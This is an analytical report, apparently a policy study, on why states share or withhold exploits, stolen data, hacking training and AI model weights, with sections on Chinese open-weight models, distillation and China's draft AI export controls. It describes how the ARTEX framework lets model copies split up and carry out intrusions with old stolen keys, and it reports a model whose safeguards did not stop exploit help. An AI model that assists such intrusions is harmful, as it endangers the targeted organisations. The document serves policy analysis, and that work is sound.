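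An exploit in use realistically lasts about ten months. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research in which the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. Exploits held in reserve may last much longer. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, found an average life of 6.9 years in a collection of real exploits. About a quarter of them lasted at least a decade and another quarter less than 18 months, according to The Intercept (2017).

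These figures are disputed. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a representative of the exploit seller Exodus said the average was closer to one year. He knows the market firsthand, but his company sells replacements for exploits that stop working. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual. The study also could not count flaws that another government had found and kept secret.

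The disagreement affects how much a state loses by sharing an exploit it has kept in reserve. If the exploit would otherwise last 6.9 years, an ally that adds a 10 per cent monthly risk cuts its average life to about nine months, a loss of about six years. If it would otherwise last only a year, the same ally cuts that to about five and a half months, a loss of about half a year. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) favours better procedures for reporting flaws to software makers, partly because they shorten the time attackers have to exploit those flaws. Such procedures would make exploits less valuable, but states would also lose less by sharing them.

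Sharing also reduces the owner's freedom to wait. Axelrod and Iliev model an owner who decides each year whether the stakes are high enough to justify using an exploit. They call the chance that it survives a year of use its Stealth (S), and the chance that it survives a year without use its Persistence (P). Its value (V) is then:

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Here p is the chance that the year's stakes reach the owner's threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w reduces the value of later gains, by a tenth a year in their examples.

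In one example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, the owner does best to wait for stakes of at least 3, and the exploit is worth 5.77. If giving a copy to an ally halved both P and S, the exploit would be worth at most 4.27, about a quarter less, and the owner would do best to use it immediately, whatever the stakes. A state saving an exploit for a war would therefore have a strong reason to keep it from an ally that isn't doing the same.

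### Why stolen data is different

A stolen personnel file stays accurate when a second government reads it. If the victim fixes the vulnerability used to steal the file, the information already taken doesn't change. In the worked example, giving an ally copies of stolen files would add nothing to the monthly risk, because the files would remain usable after the victim discovered the theft.

Sharing data can still be risky. If the theft is continuing, the ally may act on the material in a way that alerts the victim. Two services that use the same file to approach the same official could also interfere with each other. And sharing some stolen data, such as passwords, also means sharing access.

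The table compares what sharing can cost the giver and how long the partner benefits.

| What the giver passes on | Main cost to the giver | How long it helps the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for an unpatched flaw | Its own copy may stop working sooner | Until targets install a patch |
| Private malware | Defenders learn to recognise it and may blame the giver | Until defenders recognise it |
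| Training | The partner may use the skill against the giver | Years |
| Access to one network | Its own access, if the victim notices the partner | Until the victim shuts the intruders out |
| Files from a finished theft | Sole knowledge of the contents | As long as the contents matter |
| Current intelligence on an enemy | The source, if the enemy works out how the giver knew | Often hours or days |

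Handing access to saboteurs almost always ends the first group's spying, because victims notice when their networks are wiped. It makes most sense when the spies have already taken what they wanted. This fits the Iranian operation in Albania, where the destruction came long after the theft.

### Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance

Governments have faced a similar choice about nuclear technology. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tried to explain why some of them provide "sensitive nuclear assistance". The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines this as state-sponsored transfer of technology critical to building nuclear weapons, such as weapon designs and weapons-grade material. France gave Israel such assistance from 1959 to 1965.

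Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk published by the Cato Institute, argued that states provided nuclear help for strategic reasons, although many people assumed that they sold it because they needed money. He claimed that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states, meaning those that could invade the recipient, more than weak ones. Once the recipient has the bomb, a strong state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to, and may be drawn into any crisis that the new weapons cause. A state that could never have invaded has none of these problems, and may benefit if the weapons restrain a stronger rival.

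This conflicts with a common Western view that the nuclear threat is universal, as described in *Exporting the Bomb*, Wellerstein's (2012) review of Kroenig's book. If the danger were the same for everyone, it would be hard to explain why any government would help another get the bomb.

Kroenig expects a state to be more likely to help if:

1. it is weak relative to the recipient;
2. it and the recipient have a common enemy;
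3. it does not depend on a superpower for its security, and so has less to fear from a superpower's anger.

To test the theory, Kroenig assembled a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers. He found that the supplier's strategic position most influenced whether it made a transfer, and that the data did not support economic explanations.

Fuhrmann studied a less dangerous kind of help, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He also argues that states help the enemies of their enemies, but he adds that they help their allies and that democracies help other democracies. The relationship between supplier and recipient therefore seems to matter in its own right. His work is only a partial check on Kroenig's, because a state may sell a power reactor to a country it would never trust with a weapon design.

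Sensitive transfers are rare, so Kroenig's results could depend on how he classified a few of them. Motives are also hard to separate, since a poor state that sells to its enemy's enemy earns money and may weaken its enemy. And a study of state-sponsored transfers is weak evidence about people who sell without their government's permission, such as Peter Williams, the executive who sold American exploits to a Russian broker for money. Payment could therefore spread a lot of technology even if it is a weak motive for governments.

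It's also uncertain how far the theory applies to hacking. A nuclear weapon can deter an invader who knows about it, but an exploit stops working once the target learns of it. No exploit would have stopped the United States from bombing Iran. A strong state therefore has less reason to fear a friend's hacking tools than a friend's nuclear weapons, so Kroenig's first condition should matter less for hacking. A state's dependence on computers may be a better measure of what it risks by sharing hacking tools.

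### How well do the theories fit the cases?

Russia's help to Iran fits the two theories combined better than it fits either alone. The two countries have a common enemy, and Russia doesn't rely on the United States for protection, so Kroenig's theory predicts some help. In 2010 Kroenig argued that Russia and China had less to fear from a nuclear-armed Iran than Washington assumed, and might even benefit. But his theory doesn't explain why Russia would share satellite images and hold back hacking tools. Smeets's does, because Iran could use the images without making Russia's satellites less effective.

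A common enemy is not enough to make states share hacking tools. China and Russia both see the United States as a rival, but there is no public proof that they exchange such tools, and each has reason to fear the other's spies.

Sharing between the United States and its allies is harder to explain. Kroenig expects superpowers to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, yet the United States helped build a common hacking platform with the Five Eyes and a destructive worm with Israel. This suggests that hacking tools, at least in the hands of close allies, do not threaten a superpower's position the way nuclear weapons do.

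The Five Eyes platform also seems to conflict with Smeets's view that states have little incentive to share tools, though it fits better with his exception for spying. Shared software can reduce the interference between operations that Canada's analysts complained about.

Stuxnet is a more serious exception, because its purpose was to cause damage. But the United States and Israel shared it for a single joint operation, so in principle Israel was not a second user with separate targets. The worm was also built for one plant, which limited what Israel could do with it elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev add that it needed four zero-days, any of which someone might have found, so the attackers had good reason to use it soon. The United States would therefore have gained little by saving it. But if American officials were right that an Israeli change let the worm escape, Israel did shorten its life.

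The lack of known shared malware among Russia, Iran, North Korea and China supports Smeets's view that states hold tools back. He also expects them to share more training, but the cases don't test this, because training is hard to detect and there is little public evidence of it. If the ransomware group Gunra is separate from North Korea's Lazarus, then state hackers gave exploits and tools to criminals, which could be evidence against his theory.

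### The problem of controlling a proxy

A state that uses a proxy so it can deny involvement has to limit contact with it, because every order, payment or shared server could become evidence. But limiting contact also gives the state less control over whom the proxy attacks, when, and whether it passes on what it received.

Even a well-meaning proxy is likely to use an exploit too soon. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a group whose stakes hardly change from year to year should use an exploit immediately and for as long as it works. Their examples are criminals who steal credit card details and terrorists who simply want to cause harm. A government may care far more about one crisis in ten years than about everything in between, so it should wait. If it gave the exploit to a proxy with steady stakes, the exploit would probably no longer work when the crisis came.

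The sponsor can reduce this loss by choosing what to share. Access to one network lets a proxy attack only one victim. The sponsor also loses little by sharing an old exploit. If an exploit is likely to last only two more months, sharing it with a proxy that adds a 10 per cent monthly risk of losing it shortens the sponsor's use by about ten days. The sponsor loses even less by sharing an exploit that the software's maker has already patched.

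A state could also put technical limits on the tools it shares. DeSombre and colleagues recommend that governments work with sellers of hacking services to introduce registered customer lists and geofencing, which restricts where software will run. A state could use similar limits to stop a proxy from attacking the state's own networks. It could also withhold the means of adding new functions, as ShadowPad's developer did. But a skilled recipient might remove the restrictions, and software that sends data back to the sponsor would give investigators a way to trace the sponsor.

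This kind of caution could explain why Iran's services are not known to have given an advanced tool to any outside group. But Iran may also have few such tools to share, since its own saboteurs use fairly crude software.

Iran can also avoid the problem by inventing the proxy, as it did with Handala. It then chooses the targets itself while denying responsibility, though few people in Israel or the United States believe the denial. Israel was also quick to blame Iran for the attack on Ziv hospital, though it said Hezbollah's hackers took part. If its enemies will blame it either way, Iran gains little deniability from a real proxy and benefits mainly from having extra people to do the work.

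## How does AI capability already reach Russia, Iran and North Korea?

Russia, Iran and North Korea can already download strong AI models, because Chinese companies publish some of their best ones. They have little reason to ask an ally for a secret copy of a model when they can download one that is nearly as good. US agencies say that the Chinese companies trained several of these models partly on the answers of American ones. Hackers can also use commercial models over the internet, under a false name if necessary. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI, and some Chinese companies have since held back part of what they used to publish.

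### Chinese models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone, including a Russian intelligence officer, can download and alter the model. The developer can't see what these users ask it to do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well in hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the tests used both separate tasks and simulated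 networks, and the open models cost much less to run.

A lag of a few months can still make a large difference. If the length of the hacking task a leading model can complete doubled every four months (an invented rate), a model four months behind could manage tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind, about 30 per cent as long.

A second test shows this difference. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. All 41 flaws are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The leading American models averaged about 76 per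 cent. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than those models, and could not complete the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards also did not stop it from helping with exploits and attacks whenever the testers asked.

This shortfall matters to a group that wants a new exploit for a fully updated browser, because a better model would help it a lot. But a published model may be good enough for attacks through known flaws, like most of those on Israel during the war in Gaza.

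The largest open-weight models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a user needs a set of expensive AI chips. Sanctions make these chips hard for North Korea and Iran to buy. They could instead use a smaller model or pay a company to run a published one.

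### Skills copied from American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, without obtaining the other's weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accuses six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this to American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered it.

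The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Moonshot then published Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, some of the American model's abilities became available in Tehran and Pyongyang without anyone choosing to send them there. An investigator who found Kimi K3 on an Iranian hacker's computer would therefore learn nothing from it about relations between Iran and China. Partners of the United States use Chinese models too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model partly funded by Japan's government, is built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

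Distillation doesn't necessarily copy all of a model's abilities. The agencies' lists of what DeepSeek and Moonshot extracted include mathematics, software engineering and the ability to carry out tasks with other software. They don't include hacking, though software engineering is useful for writing malware. A developer who distills a model that refuses to write exploits gets few exploits to train on, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse than the American models on ExploitBench.

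The advisory is an official assessment, but the agencies published little of the underlying evidence, and the United States is competing with the companies it accuses. The agencies also say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August, so GPT-5 can't have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Anthropic has made similar accusations against several of the same companies, but it is an injured party.

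Moonshot did not respond when the White House accused it of distillation in the summer, according to Business Standard. The Chinese embassy in Washington has responded to a separate accusation, about break-ins rather than distillation. After the security company CrowdStrike described Chinese hackers as the main espionage threat to technology companies, an embassy spokesperson said that China opposes hacking and rejects smears made in the name of cybersecurity, according to HuffPost Greece (2026).

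### Accounts and resellers

Hosted access means using a model that runs on someone else's machines. American companies limit which countries they serve, but their Chinese competitors have found ways around the limits. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass on requests and hide their origin. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and their software switches to another route when a company blocks the one in use.

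A reseller that hides its customers' identities could serve an Iranian or North Korean hacker as easily as a Chinese engineer. North Korean workers already use stolen identities to hold jobs abroad, so using one to open an AI account would take little extra effort.

State-linked hackers have used commercial AI models for years. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China had used OpenAI's services, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The Russian group asked about satellite communications and radar, while the Iranian and North Korean groups sought help with deceptive emails, among other things. OpenAI thought its models gave them little beyond what they could get elsewhere, but those models were far weaker than today's.

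In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to Fancy Bear, the Russian military intelligence group. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The hackers used the model through the American website Hugging Face instead of running it themselves, and they didn't need help from anyone in China.

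The provider of a hosted AI model can read a hacker's requests, refuse them or close the account. Providers also keep their most capable models from most customers. Anthropic has offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, for defensive work. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions were in place for a time, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A hacker using a false name may get an ordinary account but is much less likely to get access to these restricted models.

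### An attack on 200 organisations

The most detailed recent evidence of state-linked hackers using AI concerns Chinese groups. CrowdStrike found that one group, which it calls Vapor Panda, began using a program called ARTEX on 17 October 2026. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

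ARTEX connects to a separate AI model and gives it tools, such as a command line, and a shared record of what it has learned. One copy of the model divides the intrusion into tasks, and other copies carry them out. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. When one way in failed, the system tried another. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

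The operator gave the system a file taken from a Greek government body's mail server in 2022. The file contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The system used them to forge an administrator's pass and read staff mailboxes, where it found settings for the remote login system. It then reached the internal network with a login key that, according to the operator, came from an email leak in 2024. A model that can search old stolen files for a working key makes those files more valuable, which gives states more reason to collect them or ask partners for them.

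CrowdStrike confirmed that Vapor Panda had got inside nine organisations, fewer than one in 20 of its targets. The techniques were familiar, and a researcher at Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in charge, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, stressed their scale instead. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes its view that these tools will allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously". Both may be right, since ordinary techniques tried against 200 organisations will work against some that are badly defended.

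Other cases also suggest that AI speeds up hacking. Microsoft found that a second Chinese group, Storm-0940, sometimes used ARTEX to go from choosing a target to holding high-level access to its cloud systems in under three hours. Kaspersky observed Chinese-speaking hackers break into schools and universities in Africa and Latin America by hand, then install a different AI system, which took over the administrators' accounts in three to four days. The security company Deepwatch described suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek to plan and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out the commands, so even hackers with access to good Chinese models saw some use in an American one.

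None of these groups worked for Russia, Iran or North Korea, but hackers in those countries could assemble much the same system. ARTEX was free to download until its developer withdrew it in October because of misuse. Copies still circulate, and Google has seen criminals use it for extortion.

Iran's hackers may gain more from such a system than Russia's, because they already rely on simple techniques and could use it to apply them to many more targets. Handala has probably already used AI to write a data-wiping script. But someone still has to choose the targets, supply the stolen passwords and decide what to do with the access, so a group in Lebanon would need competent operators as well as a model.

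### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

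One of China's proposed export bans covers AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Software that uses AI to find flaws would need a licence if it performs well enough, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). China would therefore restrict tools for finding flaws, which defenders also need, less strictly than tools for writing malware.

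The draft would also require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best in certain respects.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no published Chinese model had passed the first test, since the largest had used about a fifth of the required amount. Four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and a top-ten place for safety or popularity might be enough.

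The draft does not simply end the publication of models, as the table shows.

| How a foreigner would get a controlled model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Downloading weights that are already public | Nothing |
| Downloading weights that a company newly publishes | A licence for the company, probably automatic |
| Using the model through a website, app or programming interface | Nothing |
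| Using a copy on the Chinese company's own servers abroad | A licence, possibly automatic |
| Receiving a private copy to run on their own servers | A licence |

A commercial transfer to Russia or Iran would fall under the last row. China would not restrict online use and would make publication fairly easy, but officials would decide whether a company could give a foreign customer a private copy.

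The proposed controls are not yet law. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. But a requirement that companies register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the list took effect immediately. Within a week, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The state had an interest in calming the industry, but if the account is accurate, officials were still allowing companies to release models abroad.

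### Chinese companies hold back

Companies have gone further than the draft requires. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at offensive hacking and stronger at defense. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users could not download the full version.

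The draft is probably one of several reasons for these changes. In August, two months before the draft appeared, Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model's security risks and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon be able to do real harm. Alibaba may also have wanted to charge for its best model, since companies give up revenue when they publish weights.

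Removing dangerous material from a model's training is an imperfect safeguard. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no current method could eliminate the risk. A user who has the weights can also train the model further, perhaps restoring some of what its developer removed. Outsiders can't do this if the company keeps the weights to itself.

Nothing companies do now affects models they have already published, so Russia, Iran and North Korea can keep Kimi K3 indefinitely, with the hacking abilities it had in July 2026. The draft's exemption for public technology probably covers the circulating copies of ARTEX too, even if ARTEX would otherwise meet the ban's thresholds.

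### Would Beijing supply private copies?

If Chinese companies published less, a private copy of a strong model would become more valuable to China's partners. If no later open-weight model were better at hacking than Kimi K3, then by July 2027 the best model available for download would be a year further behind the leading closed models than Kimi K3 was when it came out. A government that had been content with free downloads might then ask for something newer. It would also matter most then whether a state that had stolen an American model's weights would share them.

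Online access to Chinese models would remain, but a Russian intelligence service that used it would show the Chinese company, and perhaps the Chinese state, what its hackers were working on. The FSB already worries about Chinese spying, so it would have good reason to want its own copy of a model. But China might prefer to offer only online access, which it could monitor and withdraw.

China's draft export controls on AI suggest that Beijing would be reluctant to give such copies away. The commerce ministry warned that AI capable of writing malicious code could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities got hold of it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Hezbollah's hackers and the other groups that work with Iran are non-state actors, and China would have little control over where a model went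 once they had it. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets.

This evidence is limited because export rules apply to companies, and an intelligence service that wanted to give an ally a model in secret would be unlikely to apply for a licence. A licensing system also lets officials approve some customers and refuse others. ChinaTalk points out that China has recently used the export list mainly for technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. Beijing might therefore be unwilling to give a model away but willing to trade it for something it wants.

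China's diplomacy suggests that Russia would be a more likely customer than Iran or North Korea. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the countries signed the agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 and that Russia was a founding member. The full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, published by the technology and lifestyle site Supercar Blondie, includes Russia and Belarus but neither Iran nor North Korea. China's commerce ministry has promised members "more convenience and support" for technology exports that they need for training, shared technology and common rules, IT之家 reports.

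The promise covers open cooperation between governments, so it doesn't show that China would send Russia hacking tools. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also members, and China would not want them to think that joining the organisation meant helping Russian intelligence. But membership would give Russian officials a legitimate reason to ask for a licensed copy of a powerful general model. China would find it hard to tell whether hackers were using the model once it was running on Russian servers.

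## Would a state that stole frontier model weights pass them on?

A state that stole frontier model weights would probably not pass them on while they were still much better than anything its partners could download. It could help those partners more safely by running the model for them or giving them exploits it had found with the model. This is a forecast based on how states have treated other valuable things, because nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model.

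### No confirmed theft so far

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND (2024) counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The two models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

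The nearest thing to a theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026 it reported that hackers had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In some cases they reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. On 24 October someone broke into an outside provider that hosts the company's servers and reached tens of thousands of files. Nobody has identified the second intruder. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and UNN does not say that the hackers copied any model.

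Outsiders have obtained information about models from frontier developers but, as far as anyone has reported, not the weights. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, describes several incidents. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge is unproven, and OpenAI said it had no current sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, according to Lebanon24's summary of a Vox report.

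Two security start-ups also say they broke into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. At OpenAI, researchers reached a large store of code, which the company says does not contain the weights. At Anthropic, they reached chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. In January, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes more than 1,000 stolen files on Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of those chips. The files would help a company train its own models, but they don't contain a finished model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers US agencies' accusation in September that six Chinese companies used distillation, which doesn't require the weights.

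A theft could easily have happened without the public knowing. Outsiders took three and a half to six years to learn what the United States and its partners had shared, and a thief has every reason to be as secretive. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that American AI developers are often young companies with "little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage". RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and Bengio and colleagues still thought in 2026 that AI data centres might not withstand them. The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore only modest evidence that no state has a stolen frontier model, and it doesn't help predict what a state would do with one.

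### How weights differ from other things states share

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary with stolen weights could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale. A state could do this, but it usually considers what it would lose by sharing. The table compares model weights with three other things a state might pass to a partner.

| | Exploit | Stolen files | Captured missile | Model weights |
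|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving one away | A copy costs almost nothing | A copy costs almost nothing | The giver has one fewer | A copy costs almost nothing |
| Effect of use on its value | Each use risks a patch | Usually none | Firing destroys it | None, but newer models overtake it |
| Can anyone disable it later? | Yes, with a patch | Only passwords and keys | No | No |
| Can outsiders trace it? | If they catch it in use | Seldom | Yes, by serial number or wreckage | Only if they can send it questions |
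| What the recipient needs | Skilled operators | Someone to read them | A crew, or engineers to copy it | AI chips and a few engineers |
| Giver's later hold on the recipient | It can refuse the next exploit | Almost none | It can refuse more missiles | It can refuse the next version |

A frontier model's files are terabytes in size, which RAND thought would help a developer notice someone copying them. Their size would hardly hinder two governments that wanted to cooperate. A compressed copy of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, is 1.4 terabytes. It would take about three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and it would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

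The biggest difference between model weights and an exploit is that the weights work just as well after a careless recipient gets caught. Defenders who find an exploit can stop every copy of it from working, which is Smeets's main reason for expecting states to keep exploits to themselves. Repairing a network after an attack that a model planned does not affect the model, so the usual argument against sharing is much weaker for weights.

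A state that stole a model's weights would still have some reason not to share them, because the flaws that a model can find may run out. Two intelligence services that used the same model to search the same software would probably find many of the same flaws. If an ally exploited one clumsily and the software's maker fixed it, the state that stole the weights might lose an exploit it had found independently and was saving. The model's developer can also use its own copy to find and report flaws. A stolen model is therefore most useful for finding exploits before the developer and its customers have done much searching themselves.

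A state that gave away a model also couldn't take it back. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about developers, who can't recall weights they have published. The state could threaten to withhold the next model, but that would worry only a recipient that expected the state to steal or build a better one.

A developer could sometimes trace a stolen model. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If the developer later suspected that a foreign company was selling access to a stolen copy, it could enter the phrase and check for the reaction. The developer couldn't do this to a model that an intelligence service ran on a closed network. A match would also identify only the model, not who stole it or whether the current holder got it from the thief. A thief could use the same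 method to mark each copy it gave away and find out which partner had leaked it, although a skilled recipient might be able to remove the mark with further training.

Recipients differ most in whether they could run the model. According to RAND, they would need computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which a thief might work out from the weights. Running a model costs little compared with training it. In 2024, RAND estimated the cost of running one at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. But a large model needs a set of advanced chips to run at all. Smugglers can supply some. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston company and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in a scheme that supplied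 China. Iran would have more trouble than China paying for such a shipment, and a group in Lebanon would have no place to install the chips.

### Hosted access, smaller models and finished exploits

A state that stole model weights could help a partner by hosting the model and giving it access, without sharing the weights. The partner would not need its own chips to run the model. The host could charge for the service, monitor its use and end it after a quarrel. If it shared the weights instead, it could not take them back and would have less leverage over the partner.

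Hosted access has drawbacks for both sides. Russia would reveal its targets to China, as it would by using an ordinary Chinese model online. China would have to give up scarce computing time, and investigators might discover that its machines were helping to run another state's operations. The connection could also fail when the recipient most needed it, as Iran's internet links did under air attack in 2026. A recipient able to run the model would therefore prefer its own copy, but the state that stole the weights decides what to offer.

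A partner with hosted access could also gain more than the thief intended by training its own model on the stolen model's answers. This method, called distillation, needs only those answers, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. Russia could use it on a model hosted by China, as Chinese companies allegedly did on American models. At RAND's estimated price, generating a billion tokens of answers would cost at most $5,000, so expense would not prevent it. However, China would probably notice if its only Russian customer asked for that much, and could limit the number of requests.

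The thief could instead do the distilling itself and pass on the result. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, notes that DeepSeek transferred reasoning abilities from its R1 model to smaller ones, and argues that Chinese companies could do the same with a stolen American model. A small model would run on far fewer chips, so it would suit Iran better than the original. It would also be less capable, so the thief would keep an advantage over its partner. The thief could explain it more easily too, by presenting it as its own work.

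If a Chinese company trained a new model on a stolen model's answers and then published it, Iran could get some of the stolen abilities from the published model, just as it could get abilities allegedly distilled from American models. This seems more likely than China secretly giving Iran the original weights, since Chinese companies already publish strong models and have commercial reasons to improve them. It would become less likely if those companies kept withholding the hacking abilities of their new models.

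Finished products, such as working exploits, would suit a partner with neither chips nor engineers. The state that stole the model could use it to find a flaw in a particular Israeli company's remote login system, write an exploit for it and send only the exploit. It would then control what the recipient could attack, at least until the recipient adapted the exploit. A stolen model might also make states more willing to share exploits. If an intelligence service can replace a lost exploit in a week instead of months, it loses less by giving one away. In that case, the theft would lead to more sharing of hacking tools while the state kept the weights to itself.

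### Reasons to share and reasons to refuse

A state that stole model weights might share them with a partner because it would lose little by doing so, since it would keep a working copy. If both had the same enemy, every successful attack by the partner would help the thief, and Kroenig found that a common enemy made states more willing to help each other even with nuclear weapons. The thief could also ask for something in return. For example, China wants Russia's combat experience against Western weapons, and Russia gave Iran captured missiles in the hope of keeping Iran's support in Ukraine.

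War would strengthen this case. A government that feared defeat for itself or its partner would care less about keeping an advantage for later. Russia's help with satellite images came during a war, as did most of the other well-documented transfers.

Money is a weaker reason for most states. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but he doubts they would be worth it. Open-weight models may be only a few months behind, a buyer could not undercut the original developer by selling access to the model, and the weights reveal little about how to build the next one. He expects interest only from countries competing to build the most advanced AI, which would exclude Iran and North Korea. That seems too narrow, because a country with no hope of building a frontier model might still want one for hacking or weapons research, although it would have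 less money to spend.

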